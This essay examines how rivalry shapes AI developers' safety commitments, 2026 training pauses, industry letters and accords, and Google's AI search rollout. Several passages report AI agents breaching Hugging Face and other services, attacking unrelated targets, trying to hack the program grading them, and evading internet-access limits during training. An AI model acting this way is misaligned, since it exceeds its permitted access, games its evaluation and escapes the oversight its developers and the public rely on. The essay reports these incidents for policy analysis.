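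In one respect, the clause is more restrictive than the critics suggest. OpenAI must stay stricter than the developer it is responding to, so two companies with this same clause could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other. They could, however, both lower them to just above those of the least careful developer, so a single reckless company would set the standard for everyone. The clause might also discourage recklessness if a rival expected to lose its advantage as soon as OpenAI responded. The threat to speed up has this effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though OpenAI doesn't present its clause as a threat.

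A less noticed passage also allows rivals' conduct to influence ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the four things it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other developers have already released. This passage does not repeat the exception's requirements to announce a change and to stay ahead of the rival. Rivals' conduct could therefore affect a release without the public being told.

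In one way, Google's policy goes further than OpenAI's, which lets the company loosen its rules only after it sees a dangerous release. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that the safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers used them. Google thus reserved the right not to tighten its rules in the first place, and it listed none of OpenAI's conditions.

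Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay development and release as needed to prevent a catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead, and it could end a delay because a rival had nearly caught up, even if that rival were equally careful.

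This promise resembles the leader's behavior in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a developer with a bigger lead takes more safety precautions and tied developers take none. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when, according to the models, restraint is most needed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were pressing ahead. Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. He also thinks the companies are to blame for the race because they spent years stalling regulation that would have bound them all.

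Anthropic's revision came within days of its dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models. Anthropic refused to give way, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. If a rival steps in that quickly, a refusal may do little more than change who supplies the technology. But customers can also reward a refusal, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

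These clauses are stronger evidence than the late reports because in them the companies themselves cite other developers as a reason for taking less care. But a clause that permits a company to relax its safeguards does not show that it has done so, and a company might include one to protect itself from lawsuits over a promise it could not keep. OpenAI has committed to announcing any use of its exception.

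### Decisions to hold back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it had not released, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Less than two months after weakening its promise to delay, Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair such flaws. Most of the damage from a wider release would have fallen on people outside the company, and a company in a race is expected to ignore that sort of harm.

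The decision probably cost Anthropic sales, though perhaps not many, since its revenue was growing extremely fast that spring without Mythos. The decision also fits the new policy. A company that believes it is ahead can wait more easily, so the case provides little evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were level with a rival or behind. Anthropic could also hold back a release without slowing development, because it could keep using its unreleased models for its own work. It said in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Anthropic lengthened the lag between developing a capability and deploying it, which makes it harder for rivals to see how far it has progressed.

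Restraint in releasing models then spread, largely through government involvement. Axios reports that the Mythos disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for new models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June, it first offered the models only to a small group of partners whose names the government knew. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company did so at the government's request.

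OpenAI tightened some of its own practices. In August it began rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came near the Critical threshold for hacking. Its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is a lot for a company short of computing power, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could serve more customers with the same machines. In September, OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain kinds of advanced training.

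The Hugging Face breach had given OpenAI its own reasons to spend the money, since a model that escapes its tests also endangers its maker. The summer's record is also mixed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

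## What developers say about competition, and their attempts in 2026 to slow down together

Release dates and written policies seldom show why a company hurried. People who took part in the decisions may know, and since 2024 many of them have spoken publicly. But they also have interests to protect. An executive who says that rivals force his company to move fast is excusing the company, and may be asking for rules that would suit it. Such statements deserve more weight when the speaker loses something by making them, or when people with conflicting interests agree.

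### Resignations and open letters

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Giving up a senior job makes him a credible witness to OpenAI's priorities, although he joined a competitor, Anthropic, later that month. But he didn't say that competition led OpenAI to put products first, and a company with no rivals might do the same because products bring in money.

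OpenAI then dissolved the team. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke out about AI's risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Such agreements keep some worried insiders quiet, so public complaints don't necessarily overstate the problem.

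The largest statement by insiders came on 28 July 2026, when employees of competing companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind.

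The letter is about the speed-up that comes from using AI to develop AI. Its signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages every company and country from slowing it alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate change of pace.

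The statement is strong testimony that competition discourages companies from slowing down, since the signatories worked for rivals and many had felt the pressure themselves. But it is also partly a corporate position. Anthropic officially endorsed it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The belief that no company can slow down alone is also a comfortable one for people who work at AI companies. The signatories were describing pressure on the pace of development in general, which doesn't show that any company cut a particular test short because of a rival.

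In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of AI and urged researchers at other companies to consider leaving too. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI would soon have to describe such dangers to investors in their prospectuses. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted by Sloan (2026) in *Pacing consensus*. (Alignment means making an AI system's behavior match what people intend.) The admission was awkward because OpenAI was planning to sell shares. Pachocki also expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards, so he evidently didn't think competition ruled them out.

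### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not want them to stop training models, and he expected progress to still feel fast.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

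Amodei thinks the widely publicized 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to study. He wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

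His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
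3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, and to find ways of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step without its rivals. Evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, much like the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Their presence does not slow a company down, so this was probably the easiest step to take alone. It could still help with the other steps, since a company is more likely to keep to a speed limit if it can trust outside reports that its rivals are doing the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators on these terms.

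### How other executives responded

The heads of three competitors backed Amodei within nine hours of his essay appearing, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

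Altman said that safety measures have significant costs and that AI should advance more slowly than it otherwise could. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a share offering is a greater sacrifice than writing a post, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, since Anthropic was already ahead of it in seeking money from investors.

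Musk and Hassabis each proposed a way for the industry to check itself. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Musk wanted companies to give competitors a week or two to review a new model before its release. He thought competitors would understand the technology better than officials and would have an incentive to point out problems. Competitors would also have an incentive to exaggerate those problems, because a delay would help their own products. Hassabis preferred a standards body, probably funded by the industry, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

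Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said every developer had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a pace that let it train its models safely, partly because it would face "significant liability" for harm. Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, had signed the July letter, which says competitive pressure keeps companies from slowing down alone. Both men could be right about different dangers. Liability gives Meta a good reason to prevent an accident whose victims could sue it, but not to prevent an accident so large that the company could never pay for the damage.

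Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed a slowdown, arguing that market forces already made companies wait until a product was good enough. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Each developer's position fits a commercial interest. A slowdown would suit Anthropic and OpenAI if it preserved their lead, and it would hurt Meta, which was trying to catch up. The executives' views on policy are therefore hard to take at face value, though they may still be right.

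### The pauses

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's response to the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Two of the companies stopped some of their work that summer and autumn.

| Company | Length | What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Some training | Its models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services |
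| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced around the start of September | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had evaded limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot |

OpenAI's August pause was partial. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were going ahead when the company announced it, while its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) remained on hold. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic had disclosed its own pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes what stopped in September, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the dates. On 23 October, OpenAI said it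 would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a couple of weeks without agreement from its rivals, even while preparing to sell shares, so claims that competition makes restraint impossible are too strong. But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because their own models had escaped control, which exposed the companies themselves to lawsuits, regulation and loss of customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that faces a large enough danger slows down whatever its rival does. The pauses do not show what a company would do about a danger mostly to other people, or how long it would wait while a rival caught up.

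Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses overlapped because both companies had incidents in July, but each gave its own incidents as the reason, so the pauses did not amount to a joint slowdown. There is no public sign that Google, Meta or xAI slowed down because OpenAI had. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models throughout its pause, so it lost development time but kept most of its revenue.

### The White House accord

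On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed, along with Sundar Pichai for Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the two-page document's four layers of control:

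1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also ensure that its models do not break into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
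4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

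None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so in Gan's model the accord would not slow the race. The layers also set no level of danger at which a company must stop, and no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the third layer, and would see much less than an evaluator who works on site.

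Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, and signing the accord did not require them to change their positions. It leaves each company responsible for the safety of its own models, much as Zuckerberg had proposed. The regular meetings could still help the companies learn more about how careful their rivals are, if they use them to agree on what an auditor should check and how much to publish. They would still have no agreement on how fast to develop AI.

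### The race to the top

Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks a company can also use it to spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he describes how he tries to do this through recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

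This mechanism is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce, so losing them over safety gives a company a selfish reason to improve. But Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread this way or the companies that adopted them, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Testing the claim would require the reasons candidates gave for turning down offers and the dates when the employers they rejected changed their practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values. Other companies may therefore overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

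Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is a public example of a safety researcher changing employers. OpenAI broke up his team, although its board created a safety committee that same month. Embedded evaluators are a better example of one developer imitating another. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and within days Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face breach, and members of Congress were demanding action before an election. OpenAI might have made the same promise even if no candidate had ever mentioned evaluators.

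A safety practice can help a company recruit only if candidates can see it. They can read a safety framework or ask about the right to publish criticism, but they can't easily find out whether testers had one week or three to test a model. And many researchers want to work with the most capable models, which gives a company another reason to hurry.

A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but Amodei concedes that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Rivals may copy Anthropic's safety practices while rushing to catch up with its models, which would make each company more careful but leave everyone with less time. The net effect is unknown because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company in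 second place can still have some of this influence, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Withholding Claude Mythos from the public was probably one such sacrifice. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

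### What Amodei wants in a law

The November essay also proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing of frontier AI development in general. The first three would mostly let outsiders see what a company is doing, and only the last two would directly restrain it.

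Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of liability, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points, and adds that liability is vital but not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

Anthropic has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily, and Amodei says it hopes to formalize them over time. Mowshowitz earlier interpreted its prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, so it most needs a law for the two principles that restrict speed.

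### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics of the July letter suspected large companies of trying to keep out smaller ones. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar charge after Amodei's September essay. He challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their advantage.

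Rules with fixed costs favor large companies. If audits and evaluators cost a developer $40 million a year, OpenAI, with revenue of $40 billion, would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would spend 20 percent. A law can avoid this by exempting companies that don't build the most capable models.

A speed limit could also protect the leaders, depending on its form. A rule that lets every company improve its models by the same amount each year would keep those behind from catching up, while a temporary cap on capability would let them catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which fits the first kind of limit better. The Next Web calls the accusation of self-interest "a charge, not a proven motive". The accusation is a good reason to examine the details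 of any proposed rule, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can still be worth having.

Some evidence counts against the charge. Staff at small AI companies also signed the July letter, and a company seeking protection from regulation would not normally ask both to remain fully liable and to leave all 50 states free to impose stricter rules.

### Would it help China?

The economist Christian Catalini asked about the July letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Amodei partly accepts the objection. He wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and that if they slowed down more, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

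This condition may leave too little time for Amodei's plan. If the American lead is eight months, American companies could slow down by about eight months in total before they lost it. Amodei wants a year or two, so he would need either China's cooperation or a way to lengthen the lead.

He proposes to pursue both. He wants the United States to keep its export controls and pass three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, to help restrain Chinese AI development. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how heavily they depend on copying American models in this way. If they depend on it heavily, slower progress on the leading American models would slow them as well, and Amodei's eight months would last longer.

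Amodei describes several levels of cooperation, which ABC News lists from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models for certain dangers before release. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. A speed limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because a country could hide a training run among ordinary computing, and Amodei admits that verification is difficult. So far, the United States and China have gone no further than setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed.

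### Antitrust law, and the laws that companies opposed

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products might well be one. A concern for safety would not necessarily excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their profession's ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that a group can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would be making much the same argument. Agreements on common safety tests are easier to defend, because the companies remain free to compete on everything else. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and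 would need government support.

Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about anything the company does alone. The law also generally lets a company watch its rivals and match their behavior if they have no agreement, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to do little more than this to sustain a slower pace. But a company would have to know how fast its rivals are developing unreleased models, and competitors who exchange such information risk being accused of collusion. An embedded evaluator could help by publicly confirming that a company was keeping to its announced limits, without revealing its plans.

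A law that bound every company would avoid the antitrust problem, but several companies have opposed such laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic first sought weaker enforcement, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The law would have applied to competitors doing business in California, so it would have removed part of the disadvantage of being careful alone. This supports Tegmark's complaint that companies helped create the race they now regret, although the complaint is fairer to some companies than others.

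Amodei also opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI without a federal law to replace their rules. OpenAI has since moved closer to his position. Days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support state legislation in the meantime. Lehane said OpenAI would also support international rules on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model ...".

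In December, Microsoft joined the calls for binding rules in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). The company wrote that accepting a race "without rules" was no longer enough, and asked for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wanted a debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. The testing would mainly affect the leading AI companies, several of which compete with Microsoft. As of early December 2026, no federal law required such testing or limited the speed of AI development.

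## Why search companies began answering questions with AI

The effects of competition are easier to trace in search than in safety testing, because an antitrust case revealed what Google's managers told each other. The US government sued Google in 2020 over its dominance of search, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. He held a second hearing in the spring of 2025 to decide on remedies. The government's exhibits included slides that Google's staff wrote while the company was working out how to add AI to search.

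### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but Google had no rival product open to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a day before Microsoft unveiled its AI version of Bing. An example of a Bard answer in Google's publicity contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

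That April, Bloomberg reported that an employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that Google's head of AI governance had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. Together, the warnings and the timing are good evidence that a rival's product led Google to release Bard sooner than some of its staff thought wise.

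Google was also planning to change search itself within months of ChatGPT's release. Google's *Evolution of Search and Assistant Experiences* (2023) includes a March 2023 slide on Project Magi, an effort to "supercharge" search with language models. According to the document, the models could condense many sources into a few key points, while search would supply trustworthy information. Magi eventually became AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, Google unveiled a trial version, the Search Generative Experience, in May 2023 for people who signed up.

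In the same month, Google's staff proposed embedding its search engine in up to 15 browsers and apps, some with AI chatbots. They wrote in Google's slides *Search entry points* (2023) that AI was letting other companies reach users quickly, and that Google had to respond or "risk ceding a new ecosystem". The project was separate from AI Overviews, but the slides show that managers already saw chatbots as a threat to search.

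Google released AI Overviews to users in the United States in May 2024. A year later it added AI Mode, a chatbot-like part of search that gives longer answers. AI Mode reached Britain on 28 July 2025, and executives said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that it was available in 40 languages. According to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, and Google had combined it with AI Overviews. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

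### How much Google had to fear

In his decision on remedies, issued on 2 September 2025, Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing focused on that threat. Mehta found that AI companies competed fiercely and that Google's models had no distinct technical advantage. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with 140 million for its own Gemini app.

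The evidence that chatbots were taking searches from Google was thinner. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought chatbots were the reason. But in the month that AI Overviews launched, Google's *Are LLMs impacting Search usage?* (2024) reported that adopting the Gemini app had no statistically significant effect on people's use of mobile search. ChatGPT may have had a larger effect, since people used it far more. Mehta concluded that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines and that no rival had taken market share from Google.

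Google was therefore responding mainly to losses it expected. But it also had a reason to launch AI Overviews that did not depend on rivals, because the feature could increase searches. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified that US queries had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since the launch, and Mehta thought the feature might have strengthened Google's position. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited AI features with the fastest growth in search queries in five years, as Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

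In court, Google had reason to make its competitors look strong, because strong competitors make severe remedies harder to justify. After the decision, the company said "Competition is intense", according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. The 2023 slides are better evidence of what managers believed, because they were meant to persuade Google executives, not a judge.

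### How Google assembles an answer

An AI Overview combines an ordinary search with a language model:

1. When somebody searches, Google's systems look for relevant pages in the search index and estimate whether an AI summary would improve on the ordinary results. Many searches get no summary.
2. The systems select a small set of pages for the model. One of them, FastSearch, is quicker than a full Google search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are not as good.
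3. A version of Gemini that Google has adapted for search receives the question and material from those pages, and writes a summary.
4. Google shows the summary above the ordinary results, with links to pages that support it.

Engineers call the use of outside information in this way grounding. It matters most for recent events, because a model's training ends on a particular date. *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* (2025) gives the example of a model trained in October 2024, which can't name the guest who joined Kendrick Lamar at the Super Bowl the following February unless a search supplies a page with the answer. A news publisher that stops AI companies from training on its articles therefore hasn't stopped them from using those articles to answer questions.

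### The errors of May 2024

Within days of the American launch, people were sharing AI Overviews that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit and the rock advice from The Onion, a satirical website. The search had found pages that matched the question, and the model had repeated them as fact. Google says it designed AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support, but this does not prevent errors when the result is a joke.

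By July, Google (2024) had told Alphabet's board that it had reduced its use of jokes, satire and user-written material to produce the answers. It also reported fewer severe errors, but the rates are hidden in the public copy of the slides.

AI Overviews also appeared on far fewer searches than the trial version had. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024) reports that the share fell from 84 percent to 15 percent, based on figures from the marketing company BrightEdge published on 5 June. A week after the launch, the marketing company Semrush had found AI Overviews on less than 0.5 percent of results pages, according to Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google’s AI-generated search results*. The two companies track different searches, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but Semrush's count suggests that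 Google had narrowed the feature before it had to fix the errors, so the cut may not have been a response to them.

The case for blaming haste is weaker for AI Overviews than for Bard. Google had tested the feature publicly for a year, and Pichai said it had answered billions of queries. Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work* describes the testing before launch as rigorous, but staff adapted most of the document from statements to the press. No known document or insider account shows that Google shortened the tests to keep up with a rival.

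However, Google corrected many of the faults within weeks, so it could probably have found some of them earlier by testing more odd questions. CNBC reported that Reid told staff in June to take risks thoughtfully, act with urgency and deal with problems as they found them. Competition could explain that attitude, but software companies often release products this way even when they have little competition.

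### What publishers could refuse

Google's search crawler, Googlebot, collects the pages that appear both in ordinary results and in AI Overviews. A separate setting called Google-Extended, which publishers add to their robots.txt file, covers training for Gemini models and grounding in two other products: the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a service for businesses. A publisher can also put a "nosnippet" tag on a page, which removes the text preview under its link. At the time of the 2025 hearing, these controls had the following effects:

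| Publisher's choice | Ordinary search results | AI Overviews | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot | Page may disappear | Page stays out | Google gets no new copies |
| Add nosnippet | Link stays, without a text preview | Text stays out | No promised protection |
| Use Google-Extended | No change | Page can still appear | Protects against Gemini training, but not training for search |

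Publishers could opt out of AI training, but there was a large exception for search. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed in court that Google's search division could still train on the pages of publishers who had opted out, as long as it used the resulting models in search (Tobitt, *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*, 2025).

Most publishers could not realistically block Googlebot. Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times said doing so would make a publisher invisible to the more than 90 percent of British people who use Google. A Google spokesperson said sites could use snippet controls to limit how their content was used in AI Overviews and still appear in search, according to Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* (2025).

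But readers have less reason to click a link without a preview. In 2019, while arguing against legislation meant to help the press, Google described an experiment that tested this effect. Traffic to news publishers fell by 45 percent, even though Google still showed the publication's title, the web address and video thumbnails. If only one publisher removed its previews, it might lose more, because competing links on the same page would still have theirs.

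### The choices Google rejected

Google had considered giving publishers more control. On 12 April 2024, a month before AI Overviews launched, a presentation by Chetna Bindra, a product director, set out six options in Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024):

1. Keep the existing controls.
2. Add no new controls, but make clear that nosnippet limits the use of a page for grounding as well as its display.
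3. Let publishers exclude parts of a page from indexing, training and display.
4. Let them stay out of features that answer questions directly, without losing their ordinary previews or ranking.
5. Let them keep their content out of the display of AI answers, while Google goes on training with it.
6. Let them refuse the use of their content for grounding AI answers.

Any of the last three options would have let publishers limit their part in AI answers while staying in ordinary search. Tobitt reports that the presentation labeled the first option "likely unstable" and the sixth a "hard red line". Bindra's team recommended the second as a minimum. They wrote that Google should "silently update" its policy and avoid saying that the tag opted publishers out of grounding, because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetization". According to the report carried by NDTV, Google refused publishers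 a choice partly because offering one would make training AI models for search too complicated.

The slides call this a "holding position", so executives could still have changed it. But in November 2024 Google was advising publishers who wanted to stay out of AI Overviews to use nosnippet, much as the team had recommended. Google's staff cited revenue and engineering reasons, and the published slides mention no competitor.

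In the remedies case, the government asked Mehta to make Google let publishers opt out product by product. He refused, though he wrote that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place". The government had called no publisher as a witness, and Google's illegal conduct involved its contracts with distributors of its search engine, such as phone makers, rather than its treatment of websites. Mehta left open whether Google's terms for publishers were fair, and regulators elsewhere have since taken up that question.

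### Competition or dominance

In *Traffic Apocalypse* (CJR, 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska attributes Google's new features to a "scramble to remain relevant" and considers publishers collateral damage. Another interpretation is that Google's power over search lets it impose terms that publishers would reject in a competitive market. In *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* (2025), Brennan argues that Google can also use its search monopoly to dominate generative AI.

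The timing suggests that competition prompted Google to change search when it did. Google had worked on language models for years, but began Magi within about four months of ChatGPT's release. Better models may partly explain the timing, and Google had been answering simple questions directly long before then. Still, Microsoft added AI answers to Bing without a dominant search engine to exploit, so dominance isn't needed to explain why a company would offer them.

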